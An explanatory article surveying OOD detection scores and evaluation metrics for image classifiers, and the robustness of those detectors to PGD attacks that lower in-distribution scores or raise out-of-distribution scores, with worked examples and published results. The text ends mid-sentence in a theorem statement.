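# Robustness of out-of-distribution detectors to attacks that lower and attacks that raise their scores

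## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and estimates whether an input resembles the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and the system treats them normally. Other inputs, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier, go to a fallback, for example a human reviewer. Developers of driving, medical diagnostic and industrial inspection systems want this check because neural networks often give unfamiliar images a wrong label with high confidence. Most research on OOD detection uses image classifiers and unaltered images. A detector is robust if it keeps working when someone slightly changes an image to fool it.

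### From class probabilities to a detection score

A classifier converts an image x into one real number per class, the logit zₖ for class k. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, and the classifier returns the class with the largest probability. There is no class for "none of these". If the classes are things such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, an image of a house number still gets a probability for each of them. Every training image belonged to one of the classes, so training did not determine what probabilities to give an image that belongs to none.

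*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and then tested them on digits from SVHN, a set of house numbers. On some training runs, the classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss gave highly confident labels to digits that look like nothing in CIFAR-10. The severity of this overconfidence varied a good deal with the random seed.

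A detector computes a single number from the image, the detection score S(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. Here a high score means ID, as in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), so the system accepts the image if S(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise. Detectors differ mainly in their choice of S.

The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

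S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that a softmax probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence. MSP is useful only because ID images tend to score higher than OOD images, even where both score high.

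The energy score uses the logits directly:

S(x) = T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

T is a temperature, usually 1. When T is 1, the score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The name comes from physics, where the free energy is the negative of this quantity. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses negative energy as the score and rejects an input when its score falls below the threshold.

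Generalised entropy (GEN) goes back to the probabilities but uses more of them than the top one. In the form that *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives, the detector keeps the M largest probabilities and computes

S(x) = −Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

with an exponent γ between 0 and 1. Each term vanishes when pₖ is 0 or 1, so a completely decided output scores 0 and everything else scores below it. The exponent enlarges the contribution of small probabilities, which makes GEN react to differences among the unlikely classes that MSP ignores.

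Suppose a three-class classifier outputs the logits 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1. The top probability is 148.4 / 152.1, or 0.976, and the energy score is log 152.1, or 5.02. The table compares this output with two less confident ones.

| Logits | Probabilities | MSP | Energy score (T = 1) | GEN (γ = 0.5, M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.976 | 5.02 | −0.37 |
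| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 2.41 | −1.19 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 5.41 | −1.19 |

All three scores rank the first output above the second. The third output is the second with 3 added to every logit. Softmax cancels the addition, so MSP and GEN do not change, but the energy score rises by 3 and exceeds that of the first output, even though the classifier was much more confident there. The energy score keeps information about the overall size of the logits, and that information is sometimes noise. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) point out in *TriScore* that some classes routinely receive larger logits on ID data, and that raw energy mixes this class bias with evidence about the image.

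Feature-distance scores use the feature vector from which the classifier computes its logits. They measure how close this vector is to those of the training images, for instance by Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre or by distance to the nearest neighbours (KNN). The fDBD score, from *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023), is the average distance from the feature vector to the classifier's decision boundaries, regularised by the vector's distance from the mean training feature. A low fDBD score indicates that the image is OOD.

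### Post-hoc and trained detectors

Every score described so far is post-hoc, meaning an engineer can add it to a finished classifier without retraining. Adding it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy and requires no OOD examples, which in practice nobody has in advance. But how well the score works depends on the classifier's original training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture and differed in training recipe. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.19%, the level of the plain baseline model, and declined slightly above that. No detector was best across all the recipes, so a ranking of post-hoc scores on one classifier is weak evidence about their ranking on another.

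Trained detectors change the classifier itself. The commonest recipe is outlier exposure, which adds a second set of images, auxiliary outliers that belong to none of the classes, and teaches the classifier to be uncertain about them. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write the loss as

L = E[CE(f(x), y)] + λ · E[KL(f(x′), U)]

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over training images x with labels y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax output f(x′) and the uniform distribution U, averaged over outliers x′. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and U gives every class the same probability. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. With three classes, the penalty for an outlier is zero when each class gets one third. It would be 0.97 for the probabilities in the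 table's first row and 0.27 for those in the second. Training thus pushes MSP and GEN down on outliers, in the hope that they will also be low on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

How much training on outliers helps a detector recognize OOD test images depends on how similar the outliers are to those images. If the two sets share categories, the problem becomes ordinary supervised classification with one extra label.

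### Which images count as OOD

Researchers test detectors by taking one dataset as ID and several others as OOD. Most now use the pairings of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and code library. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), divided the OOD sets into two groups. Near-OOD images show different classes of object from the ID images, but in a similar style (a semantic shift). Far-OOD images also differ clearly in appearance or domain (a covariate shift), as digits or surface textures differ from photographs of animals. Far-OOD images are usually easier to detect.

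The current lists come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Outliers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none |

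CIFAR-100 is the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and Places365 consists of scenes. The original definition of "near" is hard to apply to ImageNet-1K because almost any photograph is close in meaning to something in its thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet by how hard they had been for existing detectors, so "near-OOD" there refers to past results rather than to content, as it does on CIFAR.

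The benchmark version also matters when comparing papers. The 2022 release used FashionMNIST where the current CIFAR lists use SVHN, and it counted MNIST as far-OOD for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that its training outliers shared categories with the test sets, which makes outlier exposure look better than it is. Their own version keeps the categories separate but has no outlier set for ImageNet-1K.

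### AUROC and FPR95

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores above a randomly chosen OOD image. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means that the detector ranks OOD images above ID images more often than not. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one.

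FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, measures a detector at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of ID images as ID. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

The two measures can disagree. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports results on unaltered images for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over the six OOD sets. MSP and energy have nearly equal AUROCs, 89.83% and 90.00%, but their FPR95 values are 37.21% and 48.24%. GEN has an AUROC of 90.30% and an FPR95 of 41.04%. KNN is better than all three on both measures, with an AUROC of 92.19% and an FPR95 of 27.52%. The averages also hide the gap between near and far OOD sets. MSP has an AUROC of 87.19% against CIFAR-100, which is near, and 92.63% against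 MNIST, which is far.

For outlier exposure, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report a clean AUROC of 90.63% against CIFAR-100 and 99.97% against Tiny ImageNet. The second figure probably overstates the method's performance, because the training outliers came from TIN-597, which shares no category with the Tiny ImageNet test images but closely resembles them in source and format. Researchers disagree about the value of training on outliers. Gursoy and Mansard call it highly effective where it is possible, while Yang and colleagues concluded from their 2022 comparison that post-hoc methods were generally no worse than methods that require training.

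### Conventions that differ between papers

Lyons Keenan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Gursoy and Mansard use scores that are high for OOD images, and reject an image when its score exceeds the threshold. Raising such a score means lowering S(x) as defined above, so readers need to know a paper's sign convention to interpret "maximise" and "minimise". Chen and colleagues treat high scores as ID but print the GEN formula without its minus sign, so implementing it as printed would reverse the detector's scores.

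The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. The definition above treats ID as positive, as Yang and colleagues did in the first OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD as positive. Gursoy and Mansard follow the newer practice. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD images, and their FPR95 is the share of ID images that it wrongly rejects at that threshold.

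AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, but FPR95 can differ. Suppose there are 100 ID images and 100 OOD images, and 90 of the OOD images score below every ID image while the other 10 score above every ID image. AUROC is 90%. With ID as positive, a threshold that accepts 95 ID images also accepts the 10 high-scoring OOD images, so FPR95 is 10%. With OOD as positive, a threshold that detects 95 OOD images must be above five of the high-scoring ones, so it also rejects every ID image, and FPR95 is 100%. Real score distributions are less extreme, but FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both chose the same positive class. Chen and colleagues do not say which class is positive when they define FPR95, so their FPR95 figures are best compared with one another.

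### The perturbation budget

Small perturbations can change all of these scores, so a robustness test has to state how large a perturbation it allows. Tests usually bound the perturbation's l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images store the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers typically work with those numbers divided by 255. A bound ε of 8/255 therefore allows each intensity to change by at most 8 steps in either direction. A red value of 120 can become any value from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. At 2/255, the same value stays between 118 and 122.

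The limit applies to each value separately. A CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 intensities, and under a limit of 8/255 an attacker may shift all of them by 8 steps at once, choosing the direction for each. The l2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the limit as a slight change to all of them. Values of ε under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. Stoica and colleagues test at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on the CIFAR sets, Lyons Keenan and colleagues run their main comparison at 8/255, and Gursoy and Mansard use 4/255 for the l-infinity attacks in their ImageNet experiments.

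## Attacks that lower the score and attacks that raise it

An attacker can make an OOD detector fail by changing a familiar image until the detector rejects it, or an unfamiliar image until the detector accepts it. In both cases the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that moves the detection score S across the threshold τ.

For an ID image x, the attacker looks for the lowest score within the budget ε:

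δ* = argmin S(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For an OOD image x, the attacker looks for the highest:

δ* = argmax S(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Stoica and colleagues call these attacks PGD-min and PGD-max, after the algorithm used to run them, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues call them ID→OOD and OOD→ID. Neither problem includes the threshold τ. An attacker who knows τ can stop as soon as the score crosses it. A tester who knows the lowest score an ID image can reach within the perturbation budget can check that score against any threshold. If it is at least τ, no allowed perturbation will get the image rejected.

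Both problems assume that the perturbation does not change the image's content. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly. A perturbed ID image is still ID and a perturbed OOD image is still OOD, so any change in the detector's decision is an error.

### What each attack costs in use

Chen, Li and colleagues give the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If an attacker lowers the score of a stop sign, the detector rejects it and the car doesn't act on it. If an attacker raises the score of a mailbox, the detector passes it to the classifier, which has no mailbox class and may label it a stop sign. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe similar failures for whole road scenes. A lowered score on a clear road could make the car slow down or change its route for no reason, while a raised score on dense fog could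 keep it moving at normal speed.

The harm from a false rejection depends on the fallback, meaning what the system does with rejected images. If they go to a human reviewer, a few false rejections waste some time, but many could make the system useless. An OOD image that the detector accepts never reaches the fallback, so nobody has a second chance to catch the error.

### Projected gradient descent

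For a neural network, neither optimisation problem can be solved with a formula, so attackers approximate a solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). This iterative method needs the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and therefore access to the model's weights.

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of S at x + δ. It has one entry per pixel value, the rate at which the score changes with that value.
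3. To raise the score, replace δ with δ + α · sign(g). To lower it, replace δ with δ − α · sign(g). The step size α is usually smaller than ε.
4. Clip each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, then clip the pixel values of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Return to line 2 until the loop has taken N steps.

The loop uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately. A small further change d changes the score by about Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ. If no dᵢ may exceed α in size, this sum is largest when every dᵢ equals α · sign(gᵢ), which makes it α · Σᵢ |gᵢ|. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so even small slopes add up. With a step α of 2/255 and an average |gᵢ| of 0.05, the total is about 1.2.

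In a score-raising attack with a budget of 8/255, the random start might move a red value from 120 to 123. If the gradient there stays positive, steps of 2/255 take the value to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays at 128 unless the gradient changes sign.

The older fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because the gradient changes as the image changes. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) sets the step size to 2.5 · ε / N, where N is the number of steps. With a budget of ε = 8/255, each step is 2/255 if there are ten steps and 0.2/255 if there are a hundred. Either way, a pixel value can move 2.5ε in total, enough to cross its allowed range of 2ε. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.5/255,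 which add up to the same distance.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a detector that withstands it may still fail against a better attack. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that finding the worst perturbation for certain would mean checking every perturbation in the budget, so the error rate under their attacks is only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate.

### How the loss depends on the detector

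Most attacks on image classifiers try to change the predicted class. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from attacks on the detector, which follow the gradient of the OOD score rather than the classification loss.

In practice, attacks on the detector reduce detection performance much more than attacks on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried both on ID images for two defended CIFAR-10 detectors, OSAD and their own ATD. ATD's AUROC fell from 94.3% on unaltered images to 91.8% when the attack targeted the classifier and 83.7% when it targeted the detector. OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% under the classifier attack and 54.4% under the detector attack. Chen, Li and colleagues got a similar result for attacks on the classifier with a budget of 1/255. Nine CIFAR-10 detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the perturbed images, compared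 with about 5% expected without an attack, since the threshold accepted 95% of ID images.

An attack on the detector therefore needs a loss that matches the detector's score. For scores that depend on how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, such as MSP and GEN, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the softmax output:

C = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

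where K is the number of classes. C is smallest when all the logits are equal. With three classes that minimum is log 3, or 1.10, while the logits 2, 1, 0 give 1.41 and the logits 5, 1, 0 give 3.02. The attacker decreases C on ID images and increases it on OOD images.

Chen, Li and colleagues also decrease C on ID images, but on OOD images they decrease the entropy of the softmax output, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. This is safer than increasing C, because C also grows when one class becomes extremely unlikely. The logits 5, 5, −5 give a C of 4.03, and the logits 5, 1, 0 give 3.02, yet MSP is 0.5 for the first set, where the classifier is split evenly between two classes, and 0.976 for the second. An attack that increases C could therefore produce outputs with low MSP. This mismatch did little to weaken the score-raising attack of Lyons Keenan and colleagues on a classifier with ordinary outlier exposure,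 whose AUROC fell below 6% on all six OOD sets.

An attack that lowers the energy score needs a different loss, because spreading the probabilities isn't enough and can even raise the score. For example, changing the logits from 5, 1, 0 to 5, 5, 5 makes the probabilities uniform but increases the energy score from 5.02 to 6.10. The attacker has to reduce the large logits.

The Mahalanobis detector that Chen, Li and colleagues attack combines distances from several layers of the network. At layer ℓ, it computes Mℓ(x), minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image's features to the nearest class centre. A logistic regression then turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

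p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σℓ wℓMℓ(x) + b)))

The weights wℓ and the offset b come from training the regression on ID images, labelled 1, and OOD images, labelled 0. The attack lowers p on an ID image by increasing −log p and raises p on an OOD image by increasing −log(1 − p). In both cases, it increases the regression's loss on the correct label.

The original detector also slightly changes each image before scoring it. Chen, Li and colleagues leave this step out of their attack, so their gradient isn't exactly that of the full detector. In their published algorithms, the softmax attack subtracts the gradient of its loss and the Mahalanobis attack adds it, so using either loss in the other algorithm would reverse the attack.

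ATD's discriminator outputs a single number D, near 1 for ID images and near 0 for OOD images. Attacks on it use the same two losses as attacks on the Mahalanobis detector, with D in place of p. ATOM, another defended detector, gives its classifier an extra class K + 1 for outliers and rejects an image when that class has a high enough probability. Its score is therefore 1 − p_{K+1}, which is high for ID images, and the attacker raises or lowers p_{K+1} directly.

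The table writes every attack as a loss to increase.

| Detector | On an ID image, to lower S | On an OOD image, to raise S |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, GEN | −C | C, or minus the entropy |
| Mahalanobis with logistic regression | −log p | −log(1 − p) |
| Discriminator | −log D | −log(1 − D) |
| Extra outlier class | log p_{K+1} | −log p_{K+1} |

An attack whose loss does not match the detector's score can make the detector look more robust than it is. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this for relative Mahalanobis distance, which they attacked with the softmax loss. They did not build a better attack because this one already reduced the AUROC significantly.

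### Spreading the evidence or concentrating it

MSP and GEN give their lowest score when every class has the same probability, which makes the MSP score 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. They give their highest scores when nearly all the probability is in one class, no matter which. A picture of a house number, for example, gets a high score whether the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to "truck" or to "frog". An attacker who wants the most extreme score on a ten-class dataset therefore has ten acceptable outcomes when raising the score and only one when lowering it.

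An attacker can usually push MSP below the threshold without spreading the probability evenly over all classes. If the logits start at 5, 1, 0, raising the second to 5 cuts MSP from 0.976 to 0.498, even though the third class still has almost no probability. Raising one other logit to match the largest is enough for any threshold above 0.5. For lower thresholds, the attacker has to spread the probability over more classes.

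The Mahalanobis distance score shows a similar contrast because it depends on the nearest class centre in feature space. An attacker must move the features away from all the centres to lower the score, but only has to move them towards one to raise it.

With an extra outlier class, the contrast reverses. An attacker who wants an ID image rejected must move probability into one specific class, the outlier class. Getting an OOD image accepted only requires moving probability out of that class, and the attacker can spread it over the K ordinary classes in any way, including evenly. This contrast doesn't arise for a discriminator, because it has a single output.

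### Attacking both sides at once

In a two-sided attack, the tester lowers the score of every ID image and raises the score of every OOD image, each within the full budget. Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four OOD images the scores 0.65, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.65, so AUROC is 15/16.

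Now suppose an attack can move any score by 0.2. In the table, ties count as half, and the last two columns use a fixed threshold of 0.55.

| Attack | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | ID images rejected | OOD images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 15/16 (93.8%) | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Lower ID | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 11/16 (68.8%) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
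| Raise OOD | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 11/16 (68.8%) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Both | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 4.5/16 (28.1%) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Lowering the ID scores and raising the OOD scores give the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the differences between ID and OOD scores, and both attacks shrink every difference by 0.2. Despite the equal AUROCs, the two attacks cause different errors at the fixed threshold. The score-lowering attack makes the detector reject half of the ID images but does not change how it treats OOD images. The score-raising attack cuts the number of OOD images caught from three to one and does not affect the ID images. Real attacks move some scores much further than others, so the two AUROCs usually differ.

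The two-sided attack reduces every difference by 0.4. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.65 keeps its order under either attack alone, becoming 0.7 and 0.65 or 0.9 and 0.85. Under both attacks it becomes 0.7 and 0.85, which reverses the order. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the perturbation budget as effectively doubled. Each image still changes by at most ε, but both images in each pair are now perturbed, and their scores move towards each other.

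Lyons Keenan and colleagues call the two-sided setting strictly harder. If each attack finds the true optimum, an ID input and an OOD input keep their order under the two-sided attack only if the lowest score the attack can give the ID input is above the highest score it can give the OOD input. Such a pair also keeps its order under either attack alone, so the two-sided AUROC can't be higher than either one-sided AUROC. The two can be equal if the additional attack changes no pair's order.

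The drop in AUROC when both ID and OOD images are attacked is hard to guess from the one-sided results. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 detectors at 8/255 and averaged the AUROC over eight OOD sets. A vision transformer with relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 42.7% with only ID images attacked and 44.6% with only OOD images attacked. An adversarially trained classifier with MSP had nearly the same results, 46.2% and 44.2%. With both attacked, the transformer fell to 2.5% and the adversarially trained classifier to 17.4%.

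It is less clear whether anyone would carry out both attacks on a deployed system, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues themselves call that scenario more speculative. The test is still useful because it measures how well a detector separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images when both kinds may have been attacked.

### Who attacked each direction first

Researchers started with attacks that raise the score. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for most ReLU networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the classifier's confidence in some class towards 1. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. For images, they started from noise and used PGD to maximise the log-probability of whichever class was most likely.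 They trained a defence using 40 steps of this attack and used a stronger version with 200 steps for testing. Their budget of 0.3 allowed each pixel intensity to change by about 76 out of 255, nearly ten times the limit of 8 that later became common. Even so, the perturbed noise did not resemble the training images.

About five months later, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) used images from OOD datasets instead of noise in *Better the Devil you Know*. They perturbed each image until the classifier assigned it to a class of their choice with high confidence. This attack targets the classifier, but it also defeats detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence. They tested ODIN, which rescales the softmax output and slightly perturbs the input, and a classifier trained to be uncertain on synthetic outliers. These detectors caught close to 85% of unmodified OOD images but, in the worst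 case, missed 99.8% of the perturbed ones. They also reported successful attacks on a commercial content-moderation service and, with physical objects, on traffic sign classifiers. They describe their work as the first to combine adversarial examples with OOD inputs, which is true for natural images, but the earlier attack had already done so with noise.

Chen, Li and colleagues added the score-lowering attack in 2020 and said they were, to their knowledge, the first to consider adversarial ID inputs for OOD detection. They applied both attacks together, with a budget of only 1/255 and ten PGD steps. The AUROC of MSP fell from 91.61% to 10.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.89% to 2.39% on CIFAR-100. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, it fell only from 98.45% to 73.27%. Ordinary outlier exposure did not help much on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC fell from 98.54% to 25.13%. Since these figures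 combine the two attacks, they don't show how much damage each did.

In 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues studied the robustness of uncertainty estimates from models that predict a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. Stoica and colleagues cite that work and the ATOM paper as precedents for PGD-min and PGD-max. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for using tiny perturbation budgets, leaving ID images unattacked, or attacking the classifier instead of the detector. They raised the budget to 8/255 and reported each detector's AUROC separately with no attack, with attacks on ID images, with attacks on OOD images, and with attacks on both.

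## Why undefended detectors fail further in one direction

On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of OOD images damages an undefended detector more than lowering the scores of ID images. On CIFAR-100 the difference is smaller, and for some detectors it disappears. Stoica and colleagues attacked four post-hoc scores in each direction, with 40 PGD steps along the gradient of the score itself. The table gives their AUROCs in percent, averaged over six OOD sets and three training runs of a ResNet-18 classifier. Each cell gives the result for the score-lowering attack first, then the score-raising attack.

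| ID set | Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 68.44 / 57.81 | 48.73 / 25.06 | 27.89 / 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 72.34 / 55.20 | 51.22 / 22.85 | 20.79 / 3.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | GEN | 72.01 / 56.93 | 52.36 / 24.07 | 26.04 / 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 76.23 / 69.51 | 58.89 / 43.52 | 35.54 / 17.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 49.66 / 43.06 | 32.40 / 21.83 | 18.46 / 5.73 |
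| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 48.83 / 47.35 | 20.47 / 22.73 | 2.11 / 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEN | 49.92 / 47.02 | 23.24 / 23.29 | 3.69 / 5.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | fDBD | 54.74 / 51.21 | 32.94 / 30.40 | 11.03 / 11.02 |

At a budget of 8/255, every detector ranks images worse than chance under either attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack that raises scores is more harmful than the one that lowers them, by 7 to 28 points across all four scores and all three budgets.

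On CIFAR-100, MSP keeps about half of its gap at 8/255, and energy's gap reverses. The reversal deserves little weight because both of energy's AUROCs are close to zero and the published averages don't include any measure of spread between training runs. FPR95 is higher under the raising attack for every score and budget on both datasets, so it doesn't show the reversal.

The gap closes on CIFAR-100 mainly because the scores of ID images become easier to lower. At 4/255, the raising attack reduces energy's AUROC to almost the same value on both datasets, 22.85% on CIFAR-10 and 22.73% on CIFAR-100, while the lowering attack reduces it to 51.22% on CIFAR-10 and 20.47% on CIFAR-100. Detection on unaltered images is also weaker with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. For standard classifiers tested against SVHN, Hein and colleagues report an MSP AUROC of 85.0% with CIFAR-10 and 71.0% with CIFAR-100. The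 raising attack therefore starts from a lower AUROC on CIFAR-100 and probably reduces it by less.

Other networks behave similarly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a vision transformer at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for MSP was 44.8% when the attack lowered ID scores and 17.2% when it raised OOD scores. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 26.9% and 12.9%. OpenMax, a score that recalibrates the logits with a probability model for each class, had AUROCs of 34.6% and 29.1% on CIFAR-10 but 8.6% and 16.6% on CIFAR-100, so the more damaging direction reversed, as it did for energy.

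### Equal shifts give equal AUROCs

In the earlier example with four ID and four OOD images, lowering every ID score by 0.2 and raising every OOD score by 0.2 left the same AUROC. The same holds for any set of scores. Let D be the unattacked score of a random ID image minus that of a random OOD image. If an attacker lowers every ID score by a and raises every OOD score by b, then, ignoring ties,

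AUROC = P(D > a + b)

AUROC depends only on the sum of the two shifts. If two attacks with equal budgets produce different AUROCs, either one attack moves the scores further or the shifts vary between images.

Attacks that shift scores by the same average amount can reduce AUROC by different amounts, depending on how the shift is spread across inputs. In the same example, lowering every ID score by 0.2 left an AUROC of 11/16. Lowering only the two lowest ID scores, 0.7 and 0.6, by 0.4 each gives the same average shift but leaves an AUROC of 8.5/16.

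AUROC also stays the same if we replace the score with any increasing function of it, such as its logarithm, so shifts that look unequal on one scale can be nearly equal on another. For example, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it by 0.4, while lowering one from 0.99 to 0.9 changes it by only 0.09. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the changes are 2.2 and 2.4. MSP's upper limit of 1 therefore does not by itself explain the gap. Nor do the higher starting scores of ID images, since they increase D and protect equally against both attacks.

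AUROC doesn't measure how far an attack moves each image's score. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) reports two such shifts for a vision transformer with a Mahalanobis score. One attack raised the distance of an ID image, a photograph of a crab, from about 1,000 to about 2,800. Another lowered the distance of an OOD image, an aeroplane, from about 2,800 to about 600. Two images are too few to compare the directions, but measuring the shifts over whole test sets would show whether OOD scores really move further than ID scores.

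### A choice of K classes

An attacker can raise MSP by pushing the input toward any of the K classes, but can minimize it only by spreading probability evenly across all of them. Lowering energy doesn't require an even spread. If this difference in available targets were the main cause of the gap between the two attack directions, the gap should be larger for MSP than for energy, and it should widen from 10 classes to 100.

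The gap is in fact smaller with 100 classes than with 10, for all four scores at every budget. MSP has a larger gap than energy at every budget on CIFAR-100, but only at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap is 28.4 points for energy and 23.7 for MSP.

In an experiment with a different purpose, Sehwag and colleagues picked the target class for each OOD image at random, so their attack couldn't look for the easiest one. The perturbed images still reached confidence equal to that of ID images, and often higher. A raising attack can therefore succeed without a free choice of class, though that choice might still help at small budgets.

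Mahalanobis distance is a harder case for this explanation, because the raising attack can similarly target any of K class centres. Yet in the transformer experiments of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, lowering the scores of ID images did far more damage than raising those of OOD images. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell to 13.6% with ID images attacked and 49.5% with OOD images attacked. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 5.3% and 27.9%, respectively.

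The formula for Mahalanobis distance suggests a reason, because it divides each squared deviation by the variance of the training features in that direction. A movement of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance where the variance is 1, but 25 where it is 0.01. An attacker can therefore raise the distance by using a single low-variance direction, but has to correct the deviations in all of them to make it small. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which cancels much of this sensitivity. It has almost no gap on either dataset, with 36.5% and 36.1% on CIFAR-100. These numbers fit the explanation, but it is still a conjecture.

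Fort's results also show how much robustness to attacks in one direction depends on the choice of score. He raised the scores of 128 CIFAR-10 images, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and a budget of 1/255. AUROC fell from 94.28% to 27.48% for MSP, from 97.98% to 41.33% for Mahalanobis distance and from 97.11% to 71.84% for relative Mahalanobis distance. All three scores came from the same transformer, so the network and the images alone cannot fully explain how far a detector fails.

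### High confidence far from the training data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers piecewise affine networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its logits in region l are Vₗx + aₗ, a linear function of the input x plus a constant. Networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations have this form, with or without average or max pooling.

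Suppose also that no matrix Vₗ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every η > 0, there is a multiplier α > 0 and a class k such that
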